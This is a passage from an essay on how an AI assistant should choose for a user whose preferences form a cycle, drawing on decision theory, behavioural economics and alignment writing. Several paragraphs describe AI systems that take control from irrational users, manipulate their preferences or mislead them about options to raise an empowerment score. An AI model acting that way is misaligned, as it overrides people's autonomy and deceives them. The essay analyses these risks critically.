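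A designer who sees inconsistent people as unreliable will therefore build an assistant that asks them less often. But the pizza diner is reliable about green peppers, rejecting them 90 per cent of the time in the training example. It isn't clear what a correct judgement among the other three toppings would be, because the game assumes that the person has a utility function and sometimes misjudges it.

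A designer can apply the game to the cycle only by supplying a ranking. Suppose the designer assumes that the diner's true order is onions, pineapple, mushrooms. If the diner follows the cycle every time, one choice in three will contradict this ranking and look like a mistake, so the diner will appear to be 67 per cent reliable. By the calculation above, an assistant that was 70 per cent sure of its own choice would then act without asking the diner, because of mistakes that exist only under the designer's ranking.

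An assistant that used the scores from the training example would have even less reason to ask. Onions, pineapple and mushrooms all have the same score, so no answer from the diner could raise the expected score. If asking took any time, the assistant would do better not to ask. If its starting model served mushrooms most of the time, the assistant would then do the same.

The calculation also leaves out any value in being asked. If the diner valued that at 0.1 in the earlier example, the required reliability would fall from 60 to 50 per cent. The designer has to decide whether to include this value and how large to make it.

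Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind of reasoning to argue for a more worrying conclusion, that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences "would take control away" from that person. Even if the person were rational, the robot might gain by changing them to want something easier to provide, if it gave some small weight to the possibility that the new preference was the true one. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet represent mental integrity or self-determination. Both their argument and the off-switch game concern idealised maximisers, so they identify an incentive but don't show how any existing assistant behaves.

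### Whose proxy the assistant is

A designer might object that the assistant was never meant to represent only the diner. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls the question of whom an AI should represent the "moral proxy problem". An AI could act as a proxy for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, usually the user, or for designers or regulators, who can control the choices of many AIs at once. Thoma shows that these two roles can require different decisions even when everyone agrees about which outcomes are good.

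In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first it will certainly save one person, and at the second it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 such cases can expect to save 150 people by always taking the gamble, compared with 100 by always choosing the certain rescue. The chance that the gambles would save fewer people overall is below 0.5 per cent.

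Designers of AI systems usually aim to maximise the expected score, which rules out risk aversion about the score itself. Thoma sees this as a tacit choice to treat the AI as the designers' or regulators' proxy. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, Nate and Kate both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations, while the fashionable one doesn't and has a table only half the time. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers to be safe. An assistant that maximised expected value would send them both to the fashionable restaurant, applying the designer's attitude to risk to Kate instead of her own.

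People's attitudes to risk can be inconsistent too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If *u* is the utility of each prize and nothing has a utility of 0, these choices contradict each other:

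- The first requires u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), so 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).
- The second requires 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

A designer who wants the pizza diner's assistant to maximise expected utility has to overrule one of these choices, but expected utility theory doesn't determine which. The abstract for the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, an earlier talk by Thoma, raises a similar difficulty about gambles with small and large stakes. People's attitudes to the two are inconsistent under the theory, but it doesn't determine which attitude they should change.

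Whether fixed settings are paternalistic also depends on whether the AI is the user's proxy. Thoma argues that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. So people who call fixed settings paternalistic are assuming that the AI is the user's proxy.

Thoma finds good reasons on both sides. When reasonable people disagree, letting each person decide is attractive. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they didn't control and would have rejected. But designers control many decisions at once and would find it hard to ignore the combined results. Users may even prefer a common rule. For instance, each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting, although they would all be better off if everyone chose an altruistic one.

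The reasons for treating an AI as the designer's proxy are weak in the case of pizza, because letting each diner choose a topping doesn't cause deaths or create a coordination problem. The large scale is instead a reason to worry about the designer's influence. A single diner who got mushrooms might suspect nothing, but if a million diners had the same cyclic preferences, the assistant in the training example would serve mushrooms to about 780,000 of them because of one starting model.

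No assistant with a fixed ranking could fully match the pizza diner, but one that leaned towards mushrooms might still be worth using if it had information about which pizzerias were open. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that people often delegate to someone with different values, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. They show that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of decision to a capable but misaligned AI, while delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Their model assumes that the person is consistent, though.

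### What written rules can settle

Developers also write rules for how their assistants should treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes one way written principles can shape a model. The model criticises its own answers against the principles, and developers use the results as training data. Users can read and dispute a published principle more easily than they can discover the size of β or the leanings of a starting model.

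Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In the first, users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals. In the second, someone else defines or enforces those goals. They warn that a system meant to help people flourish can contain hidden assumptions about how to live, push users towards a narrow set of values, and present this as benevolence. They think some users may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development.

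A rule to respect users' decisions would forbid an assistant from serving this diner green peppers when other toppings are available, or serving pepperoni to a vegetarian. But it wouldn't determine whether the assistant should bring the diner onions, pineapple or mushrooms. If no other rule applies, whatever leaning remains from training will determine the choice.

The diner can't knowingly consent to that leaning if nobody has told them about it, and the assistant's developers may not know about it either. The developers could look for it by asking the assistant to choose among the three toppings many times, in varying order and with no information about the user. If it picked mushrooms 78 per cent of the time, they would know that the preference hadn't come from the diner.

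## Ways to help without supplying one's own favourite

Developers who find that their assistant favours mushrooms need another way for it to choose. Yudkowsky's Arbital article suggests four: serve what the diner would pick from all the toppings at once, serve what they would enjoy most, let them choose but exclude anything poisonous, or explain the cycle in their preferences and ask again. Each method relies on a fact about the diner, and the assistant's own taste can still influence how it establishes that fact.

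### Picking from the full menu

To use this method, the delegate only needs to know which slice the diner takes when onions, pineapple and mushrooms are all on the counter. The diner described earlier takes pineapple, so the delegate brings pineapple. The answer comes from the diner, and the delegate doesn't have to decide which of the diner's pairwise choices was a mistake. Pineapple also ranks first under Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice.

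The method becomes unreliable when the menu changes what people pick. The psychologist Dan Ariely showed this by asking 100 business students at MIT to choose a magazine subscription. They could have the web edition for $59, the print edition for $125, or both, also for $125. Sixteen took the web edition, 84 took both, and nobody took print alone. Without the print-only offer, 68 out of 100 took the web edition and 32 took both.

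Marketing researchers call an option like print alone a decoy. Hardly anyone wants it, but it makes a similar, better option look attractive. A designer who loves mushrooms could add a smaller mushroom slice to the menu at the same price as the others. If this made the diner switch from pineapple to the full-sized mushroom slice, the designer could truthfully report that the diner had picked mushrooms from the full menu.

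Decoys may matter less for pizza than for subscriptions. Shane Frederick and colleagues found little or no decoy effect when people could see or taste the options instead of comparing numbers. But an AI assistant often presents a menu as text, with prices, ratings and delivery times, which is closer to the conditions where decoys work.

Someone also has to decide what the full menu is. It could be the three toppings in the cycle, those three plus green peppers, or the twenty that the pizzeria sells, and the diner might pick differently from each. A delegate can reduce their own influence by using the pizzeria's menu unchanged, or by fixing a shorter list before learning what the diner would pick from it.

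### Serving what the diner would enjoy

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. Even when the diner's choices form a cycle, the amounts of pleasure can be ranked. If eating onions gives the diner 6 units of pleasure, pineapple 7 and mushrooms 5, pineapple ranks first regardless of how the diner chooses between pairs. The delegate needs to know these amounts, or at least their order.

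Some evidence suggests that people's choices are a poor guide to how they will feel. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less badly. Kahneman and Jackie Snell also had people consume the same thing repeatedly, and found little or no correlation between the changes in liking that people predicted and the changes that occurred.

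A delegate who knew what the diner would enjoy could therefore help by going against the diner's own forecast. But the delegate needs a way to learn this, and asking the diner after the meal measures how much they remember enjoying it, which may depend too much on the last few bites.

An AI could instead collect ratings from many people and predict this diner's enjoyment from the ratings of similar people. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (*Synthese*, 2026), Villiger describes several problems with these predictions. The steps on a scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" may not be equal, and other people may use the words differently from the diner. How much someone likes an outcome is also only part of its value to them.

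Suppose pepperoni would give the vegetarian 9 units of pleasure, more than any other slice. If the delegate ranked slices by pleasure, better measurement would only make it more confident about serving the pepperoni. The delegate can avoid this by comparing enjoyment only among the slices the vegetarian is willing to eat. That restriction has to come from the vegetarian's convictions, because measures of pleasure don't include it.

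Designers can also influence the result through what they measure. A diner might enjoy the first bite of mushroom pizza more than the first bite of pineapple, but feel better at midnight after eating pineapple. A designer who measures only enjoyment of the first bite has chosen mushroom, perhaps without noticing.

The measure can also go wrong if the delegate's choices change what the diner enjoys. Villiger discusses the worry that systems that recommend films can become more accurate by learning what viewers like, but also by changing viewers until they like what the system recommends. People often come to like things more after repeated exposure. An assistant that served mushrooms for a year because of a leaning in its starting model might then correctly find that the diner enjoyed mushrooms most.

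### Leaving the choice open

If the diner is there to choose, the delegate can bring all three slices and focus on checking them for poison. The delegate then needs to know about dangers the diner can't see and anything the diner firmly rejects, but little else about the diner's tastes.

Sugden's opportunity criterion gives a reason to keep options open that doesn't depend on consistent preferences. Adding options to a menu makes it better for the person, whatever they turn out to want. A diner offered all three slices can choose the one with mushrooms or a different one. The argument holds even if the diner's preferences go in circles or change every hour.

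The criterion can't rank two menus when neither contains the other. For example, it doesn't rank a choice of onions or pineapple against a choice of pineapple or mushrooms. It doesn't even rank a menu of only mushrooms above a menu of only green peppers, although this diner would always take the mushrooms. It therefore can't help a delegate who can carry only one slice, because every menu they could offer has a single item.

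The criterion also needs to limit what counts as an option. Adding a fourth slice that is secretly poisoned makes the menu longer, but a diner who picks it doesn't get what they wanted. A delegate should therefore remove hidden dangers before comparing menus.

Some AI researchers have proposed that assistants should preserve or increase people's power to bring about different outcomes, instead of guessing which outcome they want. One measure, known as empowerment, captures how much a person's actions can affect what they later observe. When each action has one predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about:

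- One slice: log₂ 1 = 0
- Three slices to choose from: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58
- Four slices to choose from: log₂ 4 = 2

Unlike the opportunity criterion, this measure can compare any two menus, but only because it ignores what is on them. A menu of onions and pineapple scores 1, and so does a menu of green peppers and a poisoned slice. Someone must also decide which results count as different. If a delegate cuts an apple into eight pieces, the person has more things to pick up but can no longer pick up a whole apple.

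The goal of keeping options open, taken literally, can also frustrate the person it is meant to help. Eating one slice uses up the chance to eat the others, so an assistant with only this goal would achieve it best if the diner never started eating. Similarly, when autopilots designed to increase a human pilot's empowerment gave that goal too much weight, they kept hovering while the pilot was trying to land. If the measure counts what people believe they can do, an assistant could also raise it by telling the diner that the kitchen has toppings it doesn't have.

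The usual objection to all these proposals is that keeping people's options open is itself a value, so a designer who builds it in is still imposing something. This is true, and it matters to a tired diner who would rather not choose. But the value doesn't favour any topping, and the diner can opt out by telling the assistant to decide. A diner whose assistant always serves mushrooms has no such way out, especially if they don't know that it favours mushrooms.

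*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about highly capable future AI systems, points out that people's goals are partly unsettled and easy to influence, and that even plain, true information can change what someone wants. The essay reviews attempts to define the difference between advising people and manipulating them, and finds none that would reliably guide such a system.

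One approach is for the AI to give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. But according to the essay, nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and people's beliefs and desires are hard to separate. This objection is weaker for pizza, because a delegate can want the diner to understand that their choices form a cycle without minding which topping they ask for afterwards.

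### Explaining the cycle and asking again

In Yudkowsky's version of this response, the delegate works out what the diner would say after learning about the cycle, but a delegate who can talk to the diner can describe the cycle and ask. To do this, the delegate must know the diner's choices well enough to describe them accurately. Whether telling the diner helps depends on what people do when they learn that their choices conflict.

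In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, several rules of choice, including transitivity. The rules were illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Participants were asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them, and their answers could affect what they earned.

To check whether participants would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed rules. Under one of these, a person who had chosen A over B and B over C would get C rather than A, which produces a cycle like the one in the pizza example. Transitivity was supported by 83 per cent of participants and its reverse by 11 per cent.

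Participants then chose among lotteries that previous research suggested would lead people to break the rules. Of those who had endorsed transitivity, 43 per cent broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule next to the conflicting choices, explained the conflict in neutral terms, and let them change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

They did the same with a rule about menus, which the pizza diner also breaks. The rule is that if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. In one example, a person chose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. When the $7 lottery was removed, the same person chose the 40 per cent chance of $6. The $7 lottery was a decoy, since it had the same odds as the $10 one and a smaller prize.

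| What people did about the conflict | Transitivity (41 cases) | Rule about menus (63 cases) | Reversed transitivity (22 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 78% | 0% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Made some other change | 12% | 2% | 27% |

Most people who endorsed transitivity and then broke it seem to have regarded their choices as mistakes. Some may have been deferring to a rule on a screen. Across all the reversed rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 20 per cent of conflicts, even though Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed those rules to be unappealing. But nobody did so for reversed transitivity, so deference is unlikely to explain most of the 66 per cent.

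Tiredness also seems to matter. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last. A delegate who raised every inconsistency in a person's life would probably get less and less thoughtful answers.

A diner who wants transitive preferences still has to decide which of the three choices to give up, and that decision determines which topping comes first. A delegate who told the diner, "You chose onions over pineapple and pineapple over mushrooms, so you must want onions over mushrooms," would have picked the topping by leaving out the third choice, mushrooms over onions. It would be fairer to show all three choices together and ask which, if any, the diner wants to change.

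Later research gives this method mixed support. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. People were more likely to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than the reversed one for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about menus. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the menu rule, though the effects were smaller. The experiment didn't test transitivity, so the evidence that people regard their cycles as mistakes still rests on the original 41 cases. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) found that some people also came to see choices they had made without knowing the odds as mistakes.

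Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transitivity. They left out the reversed rules because they suspected these had made the standard rules look better than they would alone. They let participants reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and counted people whether or not they had endorsed the rules. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret.

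One example of how regret can work involves a different rule, against choosing a lottery with worse odds. Two lotteries each had a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the better one had a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the other only 38 per cent. The same random number decided both results, and one time in five the better lottery would pay nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to find that out has a reason to choose the lottery with worse odds.

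Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the rule in the end. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule, including transitivity, except the rule about worse odds.

Both teams looked for lotteries that would make people break the rules, so neither result shows how often people would disown an everyday cycle, such as one about pizza. But together the results suggest that the answer depends on how a delegate presents the conflict. A diner may want to fix their choices after hearing about the penny trick, but may be happy to keep the cycle after hearing that it comes from caring about crunch, savouriness and juiciness in turn. A delegate could explain the cycle both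 ways and see whether the diner's answer stays the same. If it changes wildly, Yudkowsky advises going back to one of the other responses.

### When nobody can ask

Suppose the diner's phone is off, the delegate can carry only one slice, and nobody knows which topping the diner would choose from the full menu or enjoy most. The delegate could still pick at random among onions, pineapple and mushrooms.

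A draw has an advantage over any fixed choice, because the diner would always prefer some other slice to the fixed one. If the fixed choice is pineapple, a fair draw gives the same topping one time in three. One time in three it gives onions, which the diner prefers to pineapple, and one time in three it gives mushrooms, which the diner likes less. The draw does better as often as it does worse, and the same is true if the fixed topping is onions or mushrooms. So the diner has no general reason to replace the draw with a fixed topping.

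The draw should include only slices the diner would accept. If the delegate added green peppers, the diner would get them one time in four. Likewise, in Yudkowsky's example of two people who want different juices, the delegate flips a coin only after ruling out poisonous juice and looking for a juice both people like.

If the delegate fetches pizza every week, they can rotate the toppings, with onions one week, pineapple the next and mushrooms the week after. The diner then gets each topping equally often without depending on luck. Rotation doesn't help with a single meal, and someone still has to decide which topping comes first, but the delegate can draw lots for that.

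A default that the diner set earlier, such as "If you can't reach me, get whatever I had last time," has more authority than either method because the diner actually agreed to it. Such an instruction can go out of date, for instance if the diner has since become a vegetarian, and it may not cover every case. A default that the designer chose and the diner never looked at shows only the designer's choice.

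The delegate could also wait. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that when people made the same choices over several rounds, fewer of them violated transitivity in the last round than in the first. A diner who gets another chance to choose may therefore settle on an answer without any explanation, though repeating a choice isn't the same as delaying it. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky says you could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they currently like. He thinks a philosophy that denies this is help because it isn't perfectly coherent has misunderstood helping. The delegate can reasonably wait ten minutes for a reply, but the diner could go hungry if the delegate waits for their preferences to become consistent.

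Two tests help compare all these rules with serving the designer's favourite: whether the diner could accept the rule before knowing which topping it would produce, and whether the meal would change if the designer's tastes changed.

| Rule | Could the diner accept it in advance? | Does the result depend on the designer's tastes? |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the pick from the full menu | Yes | Only if the designer shapes the menu |
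| Serve the most enjoyable slice | Yes, if it respects the diner's convictions | Only through what the designer counts as enjoyment |
| Let the diner choose | Yes, unless they would rather not choose | Only through what is on offer |
| Explain the cycle and ask again | Yes | Only through the explanation |
| Draw lots | Yes, if every slice in the draw is acceptable | No, once the list is fixed |
| Take turns | Yes, if there will be enough meals | No, if lots decide the order |
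| Follow the diner's earlier default | They already have | No |
| Wait | Yes, if the meal can wait | No |
| Serve the designer's favourite from the cycle | Perhaps, if the stakes are low | Yes |
| Serve green peppers because the designer likes them | Only by agreeing to eat whatever the designer likes | Yes |

The designer's favourite sometimes passes the first test, since many diners would let a friend break a harmless tie using the friend's own taste. But a diner who agrees to this without knowing the friend's taste is accepting whatever it turns out to be, whereas with a random draw they know that each slice has an equal chance.

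Several of the other rules only partly pass the second test, because the designer still influences the menu, the measure of enjoyment or the explanation. But these influences are easier to check than the designer's own taste, because the diner can read the menu and dispute the explanation, and another person could repeat the procedure to see if it gives the same topping.

### What an AI can add

Villiger asks how far AI can help people choose rationally, and divides choices into three types. In an easy choice, the person could in principle rank the options, possibly with ties. AI can save time by finding options and facts, and it can improve predictions, as a weather app does for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. For the pizza diner, an assistant could find out which kitchens are open and whether a sauce contains an ingredient the diner is allergic to. Yudkowsky's advice about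 poison covers this kind of help, which a delegate can give well without knowing how to resolve the cycle in the diner's preferences.

A transformative choice involves an experience so new that the person can't know what it would be worth to them, and it may also change what they value. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Villiger thinks AI can't supply the missing knowledge. A prediction may draw on other parents, whose values are not this person's, or on the person's own record, which contains nothing about being a parent. Choosing a pizza topping is rarely transformative. A diner who has never tried pineapple on pizza can learn more by tasting a piece than from a prediction.

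Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in calling a choice hard when neither option is better but the two aren't equally good either. An example might be choosing between becoming a doctor, who helps people, and a philosopher, who pursues the truth. One response is to drift, which means picking an option without committing to it. Villiger writes that an AI can then "play the role of a coin toss", though the assistant in the last section would heavily favour one option. The other response is to commit, which means making some feature of an option one's own reason for choosing it.

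Villiger thinks AI can help people commit by prompting them to reflect or by producing text in which they recognise a reason they want to adopt. But it can't commit for them, because if they simply did what it recommended, the choice wouldn't rest on their own reasons.

The pizza diner doesn't fully fit any of these types. Villiger assumes a rational person and an unbiased AI. Someone facing a hard choice has no preference between the options, whereas the diner has a clear preference within every pair. But after learning of the cycle, the diner might decide that the three toppings are on a par. They could then commit to pineapple, perhaps because they want to be someone who orders unusual dishes.

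From then on, the diner would choose pineapple as if they had always preferred it. Villiger points out that an AI can hardly tell a commitment from a preference by watching what people do. An assistant that saw only the orders could safely keep bringing pineapple, but it would be wrong to conclude that every earlier order of onions had been a mistake.

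## Whether making the person consistent is also an imposition

A diner who commits to pineapple has made their own preferences consistent. A designer could try to do this for the diner by building a delegate that decides which of the three circular choices is mistaken and acts on a corrected ranking. The designer may have no favourite topping and may sincerely want to help. But the circular choices don't determine a ranking, so the delegate needs some other basis for choosing one, and the diner may never have wanted a corrected ranking.

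### The money pump

The main argument for correcting a cycle is the penny trick described earlier, known as a money pump. The diner pays a trader a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms, and the trader can start again. Many people take this as proof that circular preferences are irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how such arguments have influenced research on making AI systems act on human values. The reasoning is that if rationality requires a utility function and intelligence brings rationality, then any sufficiently intelligent system that acts on human values must eventually turn them into a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this reasoning, but designers who accept it will expect their AI to remove the diner's cycle.

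A diner who foresees the money pump can refuse to complete the cycle. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that a rational person would do so on realising what was happening. The diner can work out where to stop by reasoning backwards from the last trade. If they had onions, they would swap them for mushrooms, so accepting onions in the second trade means finishing with mushrooms. They prefer pineapple to mushrooms, so they keep the pineapple. They have made an ordinary purchase, paying a penny for a slice they like better than the first one.

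That works if the trader leaves after a refusal. Foresight doesn't help if the trader makes three offers whatever happens, each time offering the topping that the diner prefers to the one in hand. The diner will accept the last offer. In the second round, a diner holding pineapple can take onions and finish with mushrooms, or refuse and finish with onions when the trader offers them again. They prefer mushrooms, so they accept. By the same reasoning, refusing the first offer would leave them with onions in the end, so they pay the penny and finish with mushrooms.

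Even this trader can't exploit a person who never accepts an option they like less than one they previously turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's point that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation by following this rule, and it also works for the pizza cycle. After trading mushrooms for pineapple, the diner declines onions because they like onions less than mushrooms, and they can keep declining however often the trader asks.

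The rule makes the diner turn down onions while holding a slice they like less, but it restricts only how they trade. A delegate who wants to save the diner's pennies can suggest the rule, or explain what the trader is doing, without deciding which topping is best.

### Cycles that may be reasonable

Baumann also argues that some cycles contain no mistake. In his example, Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He then remembers that he can get spaghetti, which he likes better, for $4, and the extra $2 hardly matters to him. For another $2 he could have saltimbocca, a veal dish he likes better still. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, and that difference does matter to him, so he goes back to the pizza.

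Baumann gives the comparisons invented values, where a positive total means that Fred prefers the first meal:

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti against pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca against spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza against saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred cares about two independent things, and doubling a price difference far more than doubles how much it matters to him. Baumann thinks these are ordinary features of human choice. Whichever meal Fred considers, he likes another better, so he can't do better than he does, and Baumann concludes that it makes no sense to say he should.

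Baumann doesn't extend this defence to Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann calls Kurt irrational because nothing explains why his preferences form a circle.

With the scores invented earlier for crunch, savouriness and juiciness, the pizza diner resembles Fred, because three qualities matter and a two-point difference counts for less than twice as much as a one-point difference. A diner who cared about only one quality and still chose in a circle would resemble Kurt. Both diners could place the same orders, so a delegate that sees only the orders can't tell whether there is anything to correct.

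A friend might object to Fred's defence that two differences of $2 add up to $4, so he is wrong to treat $2 as almost nothing. The friend is assuming that each meal has a value apart from any comparison. Baumann denies this, because he thinks people can judge how desirable an option is only by comparing it with another. He also doubts that anyone can compare three options except in pairs. If he is right, the diner's choice of pineapple from the full menu shows only how this diner stops cycling among the options, not a deeper ranking. A delegate still has good reason to follow that choice.

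Even someone who still finds the money pump convincing can't learn from it which of the three preferences to give up, and another of Baumann's examples makes that choice harder. A person earns one cent for each grain of sugar in their coffee. They can't taste a single extra grain, so they always prefer the cup with one more. Yet they would rather have one grain and one cent than a disgusting cup with 10,000 grains and $100. To make these preferences consistent, a designer has to pick the cup at which the person should start refusing, although it tastes the same to them as the cup before it. Comparing cups several hundred grains apart would narrow the range, but only the person drinking the coffee can say when it becomes too sweet.

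### Repairs that erase preferences

A designer might avoid choosing by declaring onions, pineapple and mushrooms equally good. This favours no topping, and it stops the pump, because someone who regards two slices as equal has no reason to pay for a swap. But it replaces three definite preferences with indifference. The reward model in the training example did the same when it gave the three toppings equal scores, and the diner would then usually get mushrooms because the starting model already leaned towards them.

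*Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) proves that repair can erase much more. It considers a person who accepts transitivity, discovers that their own preferences violate it, and believes that some options are better than others, whatever anyone prefers. Such a person should presumably take these beliefs into account when deciding what to change, an idea the paper expresses in two conditions it presents as natural. If there are infinitely many options, a person who meets both conditions must end up indifferent among all but two of them.

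The theorem doesn't cover the diner, because a pizzeria has a finite menu and few people believe in a true ranking of toppings. It is relevant to designers who want a general method of repair, because it shows that reasonable-looking rules can restore consistency but discard nearly everything the person preferred. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019), which formalises the philosopher John Broome's account of how people reason, also reports negative results about achieving consistency or completeness.

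### Latent preferences

The designer may answer that the diner already has a consistent ranking beneath their errors, which economists call latent preferences, so there is no need to invent one. In one method of finding these preferences, researchers fit a model of risky choice to a person's decisions, allowing for the person's dislike of losses and tendency to distort probabilities. They treat both habits as biases, remove them from the model, and calculate what the person would have chosen without them.

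Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains why Sugden finds this implausible. People in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level, probably because its position draws attention to some of its qualities. Attention can explain why they choose fruit when fruit is at eye level and cake when cake is, without assuming an inner agent who has already ranked the two.

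Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the critics' claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, consistency is a standard for judging the diner's preferences, whether or not anything inside the diner already meets it. But all six possible rankings of the three toppings meet that standard, so a delegate can't use it to choose among them.

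Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, turns the objection into a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual states of a person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. This is hard to believe of people who make the conflicting choices about $1 million and $5 million described earlier, even if those choices are irrational.

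Latent preferences could instead be hypothetical, the ones a person would have in better conditions, but these may have little to do with what the person wants now. Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read or learn anything. That doesn't show whether learning is in her interest today, when she knows much less.

She avoids this problem by treating desires as more basic than preferences. People rarely arrive at a cafeteria with a ranking of every snack. They want food that is healthy, tasty, cheap or new, and they form a preference among snacks when they have to choose. These desires set a person's ends, and a choice that serves those ends badly can be a mistake by the person's own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because they don't know that it contains no meat. A planner who disregards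 that choice is relying on what the vegetarian already wants.

Under the same test, a delegate could correct some of the diner's choices. If the diner picked onions for their crunch without knowing that the kitchen stews them first, the delegate can disregard that choice or, better, tell the diner about the stewing. But the diner's desires may still not determine a ranking. Thoma describes three snacks: one healthy and tasty but expensive, one tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one cheap and healthy but bland. A person's desires for health, taste and economy may be too vague and too different in kind for any one weighting to be correct.

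Thoma considers whether the money pump changes this, since it might give even a perfectly rational person a reason to settle on one ranking and stick to it. But if that person could just as well have settled on another, the ranking is no evidence of which snack is better for the actual customer. An economist who used it to correct people would be adding precision that their desires lack, and might block a choice that wasn't against their interests. This is a strong objection to repairing the diner's preferences, because it holds even if the pump proves that a rational diner would have a ranking.

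Thoma uses the same account to defend Bernheim and Rangel's rule of unambiguous choice, which ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Sugden had grouped Bernheim and Rangel with the economists who look for latent preferences, and he asked why a measure of people's interests should stay the same in every context when their choices don't. Thoma answers that a customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the shelf, probably has desires that clearly count against it. But if the customer's choice between chocolate and bananas depends on where they are on the shelf, each choice may be a permissible way of weighing the same desires, so an economist without good evidence of a mistake should leave the two unranked.

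On this reading, a delegate can rule out green peppers without assuming a secret ranking of the other toppings. Thoma acknowledges that some paternalism remains, because her approach still allows an economist to overrule people about the means to their ends. Many people think we should defer to others even when they are wrong about what is good for them. Thoma asks why we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it.

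### Whether a predicted agreement can replace a real one

Extrapolated volition seems to answer the worry about whose ranking it is, because the diner makes the correction, though only in the delegate's prediction. It is most convincing when the person has a clear aim. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper could tell him where it is, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. The helper can confidently predict that the man would agree, and the man can check by looking in the box.

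The Arbital article applies the idea to less obvious cases. Someone who wants revenge on a family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, might stop if they could see how much of the wish came from bitterness towards the wearers. In these cases, the prediction depends on what the talk includes and how the evidence presents the person's emotions. The article concedes that even the terms "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and "value-laden".

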